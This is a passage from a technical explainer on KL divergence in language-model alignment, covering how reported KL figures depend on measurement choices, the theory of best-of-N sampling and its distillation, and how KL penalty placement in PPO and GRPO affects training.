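The few positions that did change accounted for most of the improvement. The team had the original model write the answers but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. For the version with sparser changes, replacing about 38 tokens per response raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's own level. Inserting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's responses lowered accuracy back to 8%. The KL per response need not have been small, since 38 tokens at 0.2 nats each would come to 7.6 nats, but over a thousand-token response that would average less than 0.01 nats per token.

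Averaging over prompts can also hide large movement on a few of them. If 10 prompts out of 1,000 have a KL of 50 nats and the rest have a KL of zero, the average is 0.5 nats, the same as if every prompt had a KL of 0.5 nats. Reporting the median and the highest percentiles alongside the average would distinguish the two cases.

### What a reported figure depends on

Reverse KL is the usual measure in reinforcement learning, but some algorithms use forward KL internally to limit each update, as Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Other papers use a different divergence. The Qwen team chose Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at any position. Its values cannot be compared with KL values.

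The KL figure covers only the model's behaviour on the prompts used to measure it. A model trained on mathematics may have moved a long way on mathematics problems and hardly at all on requests for recipes. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) therefore measured models trained on mathematics across several kinds of task, and found that KL was lower on every kind after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have also used KL on the training task to predict forgetting on other tasks.

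Temperature controls how random sampling is. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so low temperatures favour the likeliest tokens. If A and B are single tokens and T is 0.5, the policy's probabilities become 0.31 and 0.69, the reference's become 0.94 and 0.06, and the KL rises from 0.38 to 1.36 nats. Sampling at 0.5 but scoring with the unadjusted probabilities gives 0.55 nats, which is not the KL between the two models at a temperature of either 0.5 or 1.

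Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a total probability of p and discards the rest. If the policy keeps a token that the reference discards, the reverse KL between the truncated distributions is infinite. This is one reason the Qwen team chose a different divergence.

A limit on response length matters because each further position can only add to the KL per response. The KL per token, however, may fall as responses get longer. The Qwen team found the largest changes near the start of responses, with a smaller rise at the end, so a figure from the first 50 tokens may overstate the average over a long answer.

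Someone reading a published KL value should therefore ask:

- Which model is the reference, and which model wrote the samples?
- Is the figure per token or per response, and how did the researchers average it?
- Which prompts did they use, and how many responses did they sample for each?
- What were the temperature and top-p settings, and did scoring use the same ones?
- At what length did they cut responses off?
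- Which estimator did they use, did they clamp it, and how large is the sampling error?
- How large is the KL on the prompts and tokens that moved most?

Re and colleagues used 512 prompts for each pair of models and sampled 100 or 4,000 responses to each prompt, at temperature 1 and without top-p sampling. They capped responses at 256 tokens, or at 50 in one test, and scored the same tokens with both models.

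### What KL does not show

Even an accurate KL measurement doesn't show whether the movement was useful. Suppose the reference opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the policy always uses "Sure". This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL without improving the answers. Ten independent changes like this would add 6.9 nats, more than the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000 sampling.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement. They give this as one reason not to use KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised a reward. KL worked much better as a measure within a single method, where reward followed smooth trends as KL increased.

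They also warn that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially. Suppose the reference gives dangerous advice in one response in a million and the policy gives it in one in a hundred. The advice is now 10,000 times as common, but the KL is only 0.08 nats. A sample of 50 policy responses would contain none of it 61% of the time, and the k1 estimate of the KL would then be −0.01.

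KL is more reliable for detecting gross failures. Lambert says that practitioners watch KL during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. He shows a healthy run without a KL penalty in which KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing.

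## Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-N draws N independent samples from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. The returned responses in effect come from a new policy, whose probabilities follow from the reference model's. N alone determines an upper bound on the new policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

### The distribution of the best sample

Line up every possible response to a prompt from lowest reward to highest, and give each a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference model is then the same as picking a random point in the interval and returning the response whose stretch contains it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the best-of-N distribution from this picture. N samples are N random points, and the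 best response is the one under the rightmost point. All N points fall to the left of a position t with probability t^N. So if a response's stretch runs from a to b, best-of-N returns it with probability

π_N(y) = b^N − a^N

In the running two-response example, A occupies the interval from 0 to 0.8 and B, the correct answer, occupies 0.8 to 1. With N = 4, the probability of A falls to 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and the probability of B rises from 0.2 to 0.59.

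A long response usually has a tiny probability under the reference model, so its rank can be approximately described by a single number t, the fraction of reference samples that score below it. Best-of-N multiplies the response's reference probability by about N · t^(N−1), which is never more than N. With N = 16, the top response becomes about 16 times as likely, while a response with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

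### What N samples cost

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the returned responses, which is ln N plus N − 1 times the average of ln t. For the largest of N uniform draws, ln t averages −1/N. Therefore

KL(π_N‖π_ref) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The win rate of one policy against another is how often its response outscores the other's, with a tie counting as half a win. A similar argument gives the win rate of best-of-N against the reference model. If we draw N + 1 samples from the reference model, best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of the first N, and the last serves as the reference model's response. Each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1).

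The table also shows the gain in expected reward and the largest gain any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence, both assuming that the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

| N | KL (nats) | Win rate | Gain, normal reward | Frontier at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.56σ | 0.62σ |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
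| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34σ | 2.52σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, so the KL and win-rate columns hold for any prompt and reward model, provided that ties and repeated samples are rare. Multiplying every reward by ten would change the solution of a KL-penalised objective, but best-of-N would return the same response.

The forward KL is much larger than the reverse KL because half of the reference model's samples have below-median reward, and best-of-16 almost never returns them. Mroueh bounds the forward KL by N − 1 − ln N, which is 12.2 nats at N = 16, compared with 1.84 for the reverse KL.

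### When the formula overstates the KL

Beirami and colleagues prove that ln N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers treat as the exact KL of best-of-N, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a higher reward for 1. Best-of-N returns 0 only if all N samples are 0, so the probability that it returns 1 approaches 1 as N grows. The true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40 nats at N = 10 and keeps rising.

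The formula treats the N samples as N different responses. When some samples are identical, choosing among them changes nothing. The gap between the formula and the true KL is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two reference samples are identical, so the formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 16 is below 0.0005 nats.

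Long answers easily meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. Beirami and colleagues found that with the chat model Gemma 9B, the formula was already loose at N = 20 on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

For such cases they propose an estimator that needs only ε, the reference model's probability for the response that best-of-N returned. With q = (1 − ε)^N, which is the chance that N samples would all miss that response, the estimate is

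q · (ln N + (N − 1) · ln(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/ε)

When Nε is small, the estimator is close to the usual formula. When Nε is large, it approaches ln(1/ε), the KL from always giving that response. For the coin flip at N = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, the true KL is 0.46 and the usual formula gives 0.64. The estimator's average seems never to fall below the true KL. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this, but nobody has proved it. A single estimate can be noisy if a rare, high-scoring response turns up in some batches but not others.

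The win rate N/(N + 1) is also an upper bound. In the coin-flip example, the win rate levels off at 75% because the reference also outputs 1 half the time and ties. Published curves that plot the measured win rate of best-of-N against the KL formula therefore understate the win rate it achieves at a given divergence.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

The estimator assumes that no two responses have the same reward. A verifiable reward gives thousands of different correct solutions the same score, so the estimate can be far too high even if all the samples are different.

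Suppose the reference solves a problem 20% of the time, so that best-of-4 succeeds 59% of the time, as in the two-response example. If best-of-4 breaks ties at random, correct solutions keep the relative odds they had in the reference, and the divergence depends only on the success rate. The divergence is then 0.36 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula, and the win rate is 70% instead of 80%. The estimator would not help, because each solution has a tiny ε and the estimate would stay near 0.64. Computing the KL from the success rates before and after selection avoids this overestimate.

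Best-of-N is also exactly optimal for this reward because it keeps those relative odds. Tilting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). Best-of-4 raises them from 0.25 to 1.44, a factor of 5.77, so it samples from the tilted distribution with β = 1/ln 5.77, or about 0.57.

The equivalent β depends on the prompt. At N = 4, it is 0.72 if the reference succeeds once in a thousand tries, 0.37 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.14 if it succeeds 90% of the time. So a fixed N acts like a weaker KL penalty on easy problems than on difficult ones. Under a limit on the average KL across prompts, the best policy uses the same β for every prompt, so best-of-N can be optimal on each prompt and still divide the total divergence among them imperfectly.

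### How close best-of-N comes to the frontier

When rewards have no ties, best-of-N also exactly solves a penalised problem with a different reward. The multiplier N · t^(N−1) is proportional to exp((N − 1) · ln t). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that this gives the tilted distribution for a reward of ln t and a penalty coefficient of 1/(N − 1). They note that this reward discourages bad responses more than it encourages excellent ones, because ln t falls steeply as t approaches zero.

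Few developers aim to maximise ln t. If the goal is to maximise the win rate, the reward should be t, because a response at quantile t beats a fraction t of the reference's samples. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compares best-of-N with the policy that has the highest win rate at the same KL. The gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. By N = 16 the gap is about 0.01 percentage points. Best-of-16 nearly always returns a response with t close to 1, where ln t is almost the same as t − 1, so the two rewards differ by little more than a constant.

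Best-of-N matches the tilted distribution less closely when reward is normally distributed. It gains between 91% and 94% of the maximum in the table, and the best-of-16 distribution is 0.29 nats from the tilted distribution with the same KL from the reference. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate conversion between N and β under strong assumptions. This gives a β of about 0.62σ for N = 16 and 0.32σ for N = 1,000, so a sixtyfold increase in samples only halves β.

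*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for rewards without ties, best-of-N and the tilted distribution coincide exactly when the reward has a maximum and the amounts by which the reference's samples fall short of it follow an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is s, best-of-N equals the tilted distribution with β = s/(N − 1).

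This condition may help explain a numerical result in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. In tests with randomly generated models and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL between best-of-N and the optimal policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for any N up to 1,000. The rewards were logarithms of random probabilities, and the logarithm of a uniform random number has exactly the required exponential shape. Rewards from real reward models may not have this shape.

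The same paper proves that the two policies converge as responses get longer. The proof assumes that the model draws every token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, which no real language model satisfies. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend it to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring contexts. In both versions, the divergence per token shrinks to zero, but the total for a whole response may not. N must also grow exponentially with length. A 500-token response requires about 150 samples at 0.01 nats per token, but more than 10²¹ at 0.1 nats per token.

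All these comparisons assume the reward is correct. Huang and colleagues (2025) allowed for errors in it and concluded that best-of-N was suboptimal, because a more complicated selection rule had a better guarantee on expected true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, trace that conclusion to how the earlier analysis measured success and error. It assumed that the reward model's scores had a small squared error, but rescaling the scores changes that error without changing which sample best-of-N picks. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward rank two reference samples differently, and they judge the result by win rate. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal in both the win rate it reaches and the number of samples it needs, though too large an N still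 selects for the reward model's mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a well-tuned best-of-N also mostly did better than the more complicated rule.

### Why the number of samples grows exponentially

For large N, the KL divergence is about ln N − 1, so reaching K nats takes roughly exp(K + 1) samples. Each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. Reaching 20 nats takes about 1.3 billion samples, although 20 nats spread over a 500-token response is only 0.04 nats per token.

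A method that only selects from the reference model's samples needs about exp(K) of them to reach a divergence of K nats, however it chooses among them. This is because a typical response from the new policy is about exp(K) times as likely under that policy as under the reference. Training can go further because it changes the probabilities themselves, so the next round of samples comes from the improved model.

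The samples also bring diminishing returns. With normal rewards, the first 16 samples gain 1.77σ, and the next 984 add only 1.47σ.

Rewind-and-repeat, a variation on best-of-N, draws one response at a time and stops at the first whose reward reaches a threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that if a fraction w of reference samples reach the threshold, the method needs 1/w samples on average, has a KL of ln(1/w) and wins against the reference with probability 1 − w/2. With w = 0.25, it reaches an 87.5% win rate with four samples on average, at 1.39 nats. Best-of-N needs seven samples for the same win rate but only 1.09 nats. Rewind-and-repeat is therefore better when computation is scarce, and best-of-N when divergence is the main concern. Rewind-and-repeat also has a less predictable running time, because a hard prompt may take a very large number of attempts.

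The other variation generates several candidates for the next block of text, keeps the best and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally gives a similar tradeoff between reward and KL with an N about ten times smaller. The method has to score unfinished responses, which an ordinary reward model may not do well.

Developers can often choose N by experiment, because a single pool of scored samples can be used to evaluate many values of N. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses one such pool to estimate the quality of each candidate N without access to the model's probabilities. One of its rules chooses N by the lower end of a confidence interval on the improvement, which guards against choosing a value that only appears to help. This rule selected effective values on GSM8K, a set of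 school mathematics problems.

### Soft best-of-N

Best-of-N always returns the top-scoring candidate, however narrow its lead. Soft best-of-N instead picks candidate i at random, with a probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/β). The coefficient β acts as a temperature:

- As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N.
- As β grows very large, every candidate becomes equally likely, which is the same as taking one sample from the reference.
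- With β fixed and N growing, the output approaches the tilted distribution for that β.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) cites a proof by Verdun and colleagues that the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to soft best-of-N shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The paper also describes Best-of-Poisson, which approximates that distribution by drawing a random number of candidates.

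In the 20% example with β = 0.5, the tilted distribution succeeds 65% of the time. Soft best-of-4 succeeds only 45% of the time, because four samples often contain no correct answer, and the random selection sometimes picks a wrong answer even when a correct one is available. With 16 samples, soft best-of-n succeeds 60% of the time.

Ordinary best-of-4 succeeds 59% of the time, so here the softer rule wastes samples. With a right-or-wrong reward, both methods lie exactly on the frontier, so the softer rule doesn't offer a better tradeoff between reward and divergence. Its advantage is that a developer can set any β and, with enough samples, apply the same β to easy and hard prompts, which a fixed N can't do.

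Temperature also limits the divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that

KL ≤ ln(N / (1 + (N − 1) · exp(−1/β)))

At β = 0.5, this gives a bound of 1.05 nats for N = 4 and 1.66 for N = 16, and the bound never exceeds 1/β, or 2 nats, for any number of samples. It is loose at low temperatures, where it approaches ln N, which is larger than the value for ordinary best-of-N. Aminian and colleagues found that the softer choice helps most when the proxy reward is poor.

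### Training the selection into a model

Best-of-N generates and scores N responses for every answer it returns. A model trained to produce the best-of-N distribution directly needs only one sample per answer.

Gui and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 106,754 prompts in their dialogue experiment, or about 854,000 in all. Serving best-of-8 directly would take seven more responses per answer than serving a model trained to imitate it, so after about 122,000 answers the trained model would have saved as many responses as were generated for its training data. Training takes additional compute, but a busy service would still save more than the total quickly.

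The simplest way to train a model to match best-of-N sampling is supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses. With unlimited data, this would reproduce the best-of-N distribution exactly, but Gui and colleagues found that in practice it barely improved on the reference model. With eight samples per prompt, the method discards seven and makes no use of how they differ from the winner.

Their own method, BoNBoN, also keeps the worst of the N responses. Under the true best-of-N distribution, the average log-probability gap between best and worst exceeds the gap under the reference by a known amount:

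(N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

The target gap is 1 nat for N = 2 and 18.2 nats for N = 8. BoNBoN trains the policy towards this target with a squared-error loss, so it has no penalty coefficient to tune. However, the gap can also widen when both responses become less likely, if the worse one falls faster. In the paper's experiments, the lost probability tended to move to very long responses. Adding the fine-tuning loss on the winning responses fixes this by keeping their probability up.

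BoNBoN was tested with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and summarisation. The resulting model came closer to best-of-8 than the other trained models did. DPO could match its win rate, but only at settings that nearly doubled the average response length. The same reward model was used to select the training examples and score the results, so the experiment shows how well the model learned to imitate best-of-8, but not whether people would prefer its answers.

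BOND, developed by Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also learns from the current policy's samples. It estimates each sample's quantile by comparing its reward with those of several reference samples for the same prompt, 16 in one experiment. Reinforcement learning with the log of this quantile as the reward and 1/(N − 1) as the penalty coefficient then minimises the reverse KL, from the policy to best-of-N. BOND combines this with fine-tuning on winners, which minimises the forward KL, from best-of-N to the policy. On news summaries with N = 8, the combination reduced both divergences, while fine-tuning on winners alone gave clearly lower quantiles.

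Amini, Vieira and colleagues minimise only the reverse KL in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024). Their model came closer to best-of-N than any other they trained and did better than ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but best-of-N remained the most effective method.

Changing N or the reward model takes one line of code in best-of-N, but a model trained to imitate best-of-N has to be trained again. Best-of-N can only return text that the reference model wrote, and it makes no response more than N times as likely as before. Training removes that limit and changes the weights used for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the reward. The KL formula gives the divergence of best-of-N, so developers have to measure the trained model's divergence separately. Gui and colleagues found large changes in response length that even the measured divergence did not reflect.

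Training can avoid the need for exponentially many samples. The best of two responses, each of which was already the best of two, is the best of four. BOND therefore trains the model to match best-of-2, makes the result the new starting point, and repeats. Ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024, which is 5.93 nats from the original model, without comparing 1,024 responses. Small rounds also help because 16 samples are too few to tell whether a response is in the top 1% or the top 5%, and a large N magnifies such errors. But each round starts from what the previous one learned, so mistakes carry over.

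## Training with a penalty on divergence

Reinforcement learning avoids the exponentially large number of samples that best-of-N needs by changing the policy slightly, sampling from the changed policy and repeating. The KL penalty takes only a few lines of code, but where those lines go determines which divergence, if any, the training limits.

### One training step

With the penalty inside the reward, a training step has five parts:

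1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response with the reward model or an automatic check.
3. Compute each response's log-ratio, ln(π/π_ref), and subtract β times this from its reward.
4. Subtract a baseline, such as the average penalised reward of the responses to the same prompt. The result is the response's advantage.
5. Adjust the weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

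In the two-response example, the reference gives the correct answer B a probability of 0.2, and β is 0.5. At the start the policy equals the reference, so the log-ratios are zero and the penalised rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. When training has raised B's probability to 0.6, the penalised rewards are 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B. A's reward now includes a bonus because the policy gives A less often than the reference does. The advantages are −0.06 for A and +0.04 for B, so B's probability still rises, but slowly. When it reaches 0.649, both penalised rewards are 0.41 and both advantages are zero. The policy now equals the tilted distribution, the only one at which all responses have the same penalised reward.

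Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for training on human feedback, applies the penalty token by token and trains a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), popular with verifiable rewards, drops the critic and uses the average reward of a group of responses. It also moves the penalty out of the reward and into the loss, the quantity that training lowers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, give both forms, which amount to this at each token:

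PPO: penalised reward = reward − β · ln(π/π_ref)

GRPO: loss = −(advantage term) + β · k3

Penalizing with k1, which is the log-ratio, affects training differently from penalizing with k3, even though both average to the true KL. This is because training follows the gradient of the penalty, the direction in which it changes fastest as the weights change.

### What each placement optimises

Let f be the KL estimate for a sampled response, and let ∇ stand for the gradient. The average of f depends on the weights in two ways: they set the probability of each response, and they appear inside f. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

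∇E_π[f] = E_π[f · ∇ln π] + E_π[∇f]

A divergence estimate in the reward contributes only the first term, because the update multiplies each response's reward by ∇ln π. An estimate in the loss contributes only the second term, because the software that computes gradients treats the sampled responses as fixed.

For k1, the second term is always zero. Since k1 is ln π − ln π_ref and the reference is frozen, ∇k1 equals ∇ln π, and

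E_π[∇ln π] = Σ π · (∇π/π) = ∇Σ π = ∇1 = 0

So k1 in the reward gives the whole gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), while k1 in the loss gives no penalty on average, only noise.

For k3, with ρ = π_ref/π as before, ∇k3 = (1 − ρ) · ∇ln π. The 1 averages to zero, which leaves

E_π[∇k3] = −Σ π · ρ · ∇ln π = −Σ π_ref · ∇ln π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes the effect as incidental. It comes entirely from the ρ − 1 term that k3 adds to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ would leave the average estimate unchanged but multiply the penalty's gradient by λ.

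When k3 is used in the reward, its gradient is the correct gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. The table gives the gradient with respect to the log-odds of B for all four cases in the two-response example. A positive value moves the policy back towards the reference, and a negative value moves it further away.

| Penalty | Average gradient | B at 60% | B at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.430 | 0.008 |
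| k1 in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in loss | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.400 | 0.799 |
| k3 in reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.030 | −0.791 |

Using k3 in the loss is a good substitute for the correct penalty when the policy is near the reference. When the policy is far from the reference, k3 pulls it back almost 100 times too strongly, and nearly all of that pull comes from the one sample in a thousand that is A.

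With k3 in the reward, the penalty starts to push the policy away from the reference model once the probability of B passes about 66%. When A is rare, its k3 is very large, so each A that appears gets a very low reward and training makes A rarer still. Under k1, the same response earns a bonus.

The two choices that look stable, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, also lead to different final policies. Using k1 in the reward leads to the tilted distribution, while using k3 in the loss leads to the forward-KL optimum given earlier, β · π_ref/(Λ − r). At β = 0.5, B has a probability of 64.9% under the tilted distribution and 65.3% under the forward-KL optimum. At β = 0.1, these probabilities are 99.98% and 92%. In simulations with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos found that policies trained with k3 in the loss settled near the forward-KL optimum, and came closer to it with more samples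 per update.

### Correcting the gradient

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open Chinese model, describes a practical problem with using k3 in the loss. Tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference receive disproportionately large weights, and the resulting noisy updates degrade later samples. To correct this, the report multiplies k3 by w = π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that produced the samples.

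Zhang and colleagues derive the same weight as a correction for slightly outdated samples, but it also matters when the samples are fresh. In that case w equals 1, but its gradient does not vanish, and it supplies the missing term:

∇(w · k3) = k3 · ∇ln π + (1 − ρ) · ∇ln π = k1 · ∇ln π

The rare response A had a weight of −799 under plain k3. With the correction, its weight is −6.7, the same as with k1 in the reward.

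The estimator k2, half the squared log-ratio, has this same gradient when it is in the loss, so a biased estimator of the KL's value can still give the right gradient for reducing it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the value of k3 but trains on the gradient of k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the estimators on Sudoku, using a language model that doesn't write strictly from left to right. With k1 in the loss, performance fluctuated and then fell to zero midway through training, while with k2 it improved steadily.

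None of these loss terms accounts for how a token affects divergence later in the response. Suppose the policy and the reference give an opening token the same probability, but the policy diverges from the reference by 5 nats over the text that follows. The full gradient makes that opening less likely because of the later divergence, but a penalty computed separately at each token does not. Putting k1 in the reward avoids the problem if each token's advantage includes the log-ratios of all later tokens. For the same reason, k3 in the loss gives the forward-KL gradient only for a fixed prefix. The prefixes come from the policy, whereas a true forward KL over whole responses would take them from the reference.

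### What happens in real training runs

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and also trained without a penalty. They used each batch of samples for only one update, so the training was fully on-policy, as the derivations above assume.

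With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, Qwen was unstable at two of the four values and Llama at all except 0.1. Qwen's stable runs performed about as well as training without a penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages to zero. With four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen with k1 in the loss collapsed at every β. Noise in the gradient can still destabilize training even though it averages to zero, and a larger β amplifies it.

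Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. The team compared the two on mathematics (MATH500 and the harder MATH2) and on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher on every test with both models. Its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science for Qwen, but 16% and 4% for Llama, so the experiment doesn't establish that the correct gradient helps mainly with unfamiliar tasks.

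The comparison holds β equal, however, and the same β can mean a stronger penalty in one placement than in the other. Smaller values of β gave better scores in both. Qwen's accuracy, in per cent, suggests how much this could matter:

| Test | Before training | k1 in reward, β = 0.05 | k3 in loss, β = 0.05 | k1 in reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| MATH2 | 22.6 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 34.6 |
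| Physics | 28.2 | 50.8 | 42.9 | 41.9 |
| Chemistry | 25.0 | 43.1 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| Biology | 39.8 | 64.7 | 52.5 | 51.7 |

The last two columns are nearly the same. For Qwen, switching from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward had about the same effect on scores as halving β. The columns differ more for Llama, where k1 at β = 0.1 scored 4 points higher than k3 at β = 0.05 on MATH500 and 4 points lower on chemistry. Shah and colleagues also found that forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, which is consistent with a stronger penalty, though they don't regard this as an explanation of the difference in scores.

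Tang and Munos found similar results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and plotted reward against measured KL, which avoids the problem of comparing values of β. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves. k1 in the loss had the highest KL for a given reward. The choice mattered more when the models started far apart. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the correct gradient reduced the reverse KL, but k3 in the loss barely did.

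The strongest evidence that gradients matter comes from a smaller experiment by Shah and colleagues. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, because each placement supplies one of the two terms in the product rule. Using k3 in the reward alone had made training fail, but using it in both places at β = 0.1 was stable and scored 59% on biology after 150 steps, compared with 44% for k3 in the loss alone. Even here, a difference in penalty strength could explain part of the gap in scores.

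A forward-KL penalty chosen deliberately isn't necessarily worse than a reverse-KL one. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with correctly weighted penalties in each direction. In one version of their method, the best scores with forward KL were 59.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 50.3% on the 2025 one, compared with 57.8% and 52.1% with reverse KL. The two directions should behave alike in this setup because the reference model was a recent copy of the policy, which kept the two models close.

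Large training systems often run asynchronously, generating new responses while still updating on older ones. Shah and colleagues let the model that wrote the responses lag by up to about ten updates and set β to 0.005. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward again did better on the mathematics and science tests, scoring 66.4% against 63.7% on MATH500. With samples this old, none of the four placements gives the correct gradient, so the derivations can't fully explain the result.

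### Limits on each step

A penalty on divergence from a fixed reference wasn't designed to handle outdated samples. Samples from an old policy reflect how good that policy's responses were, and they become less informative as the new policy moves away from it. Many systems therefore also limit how far the new policy can move from the one that produced the samples. These two policies can differ even before any update, because the software that generates text quickly and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

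PPO's limit is clipping, which GRPO also uses. For each sampled token, it computes w = π/π_old and maximises

min(w · advantage, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage)

where clip replaces values outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a negative advantage stops after a fall of 20%. Clipping never blocks movement back towards the old policy.

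In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this ratio, w, is a poor measure of change when the vocabulary is large. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, w is 100 and clipping stops the update, though the probability has changed by only about 0.01. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change, but w is 0.81 and the update continues. Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), ignores a token's gradient if the update would move the policy further from the old one and the divergence at that position already exceeds a threshold δ. The simplest version measures divergence as |π − π_old| for the sampled token. With δ = 0.1, it would allow the first change and stop the second once the probability fell below 0.89.

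One experiment tested whether training needs any limit on divergence, using 1,460 mathematics problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve. A stable method should eventually reach 100% on these. DPPO came close, but without a limit, the gap between the training and generating models grew until performance collapsed, even at very low learning rates.

The limit on divergence had to be measured from the probabilities recorded when the text was generated. Some systems instead recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software, which hides the mismatch between that software and the software that generated the text. Switching to recomputed probabilities made a stable DPPO run collapse.

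Very few updates seem to cause the trouble. To prevent it in an otherwise unlimited run, it was enough to block updates that had lowered the probability of a token in a below-average response by more than 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. Qi and colleagues suggest that punishing a token to which the model assigns a very high probability can damage what it has learned, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

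In five larger set-ups, most of them with a 30-billion-parameter model, DPPO improved faster than the clipping baseline and avoided the collapses that affected the other methods. The theory is less convincing as a guide to setting δ. For rewards no larger than 1, one theorem limits the error in the predicted improvement to 2T(T − 1)D², where T is the response length and D is the largest fraction of probability moved at any position. With 500 tokens and D = 0.01, the limit is about 50, which is too large compared with the rewards to guarantee any improvement.

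DPPO and clipping can stop a token's probability from moving further from the old policy, but they don't move it back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cut-off with a weight of 1 − |π − π_old|/δ on updates that move away from the old policy. The weight shrinks to zero at the threshold δ and becomes negative beyond it, which reverses the update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* instead discards whole responses with negative advantages when the policy has diverged too far from the one that generated them.

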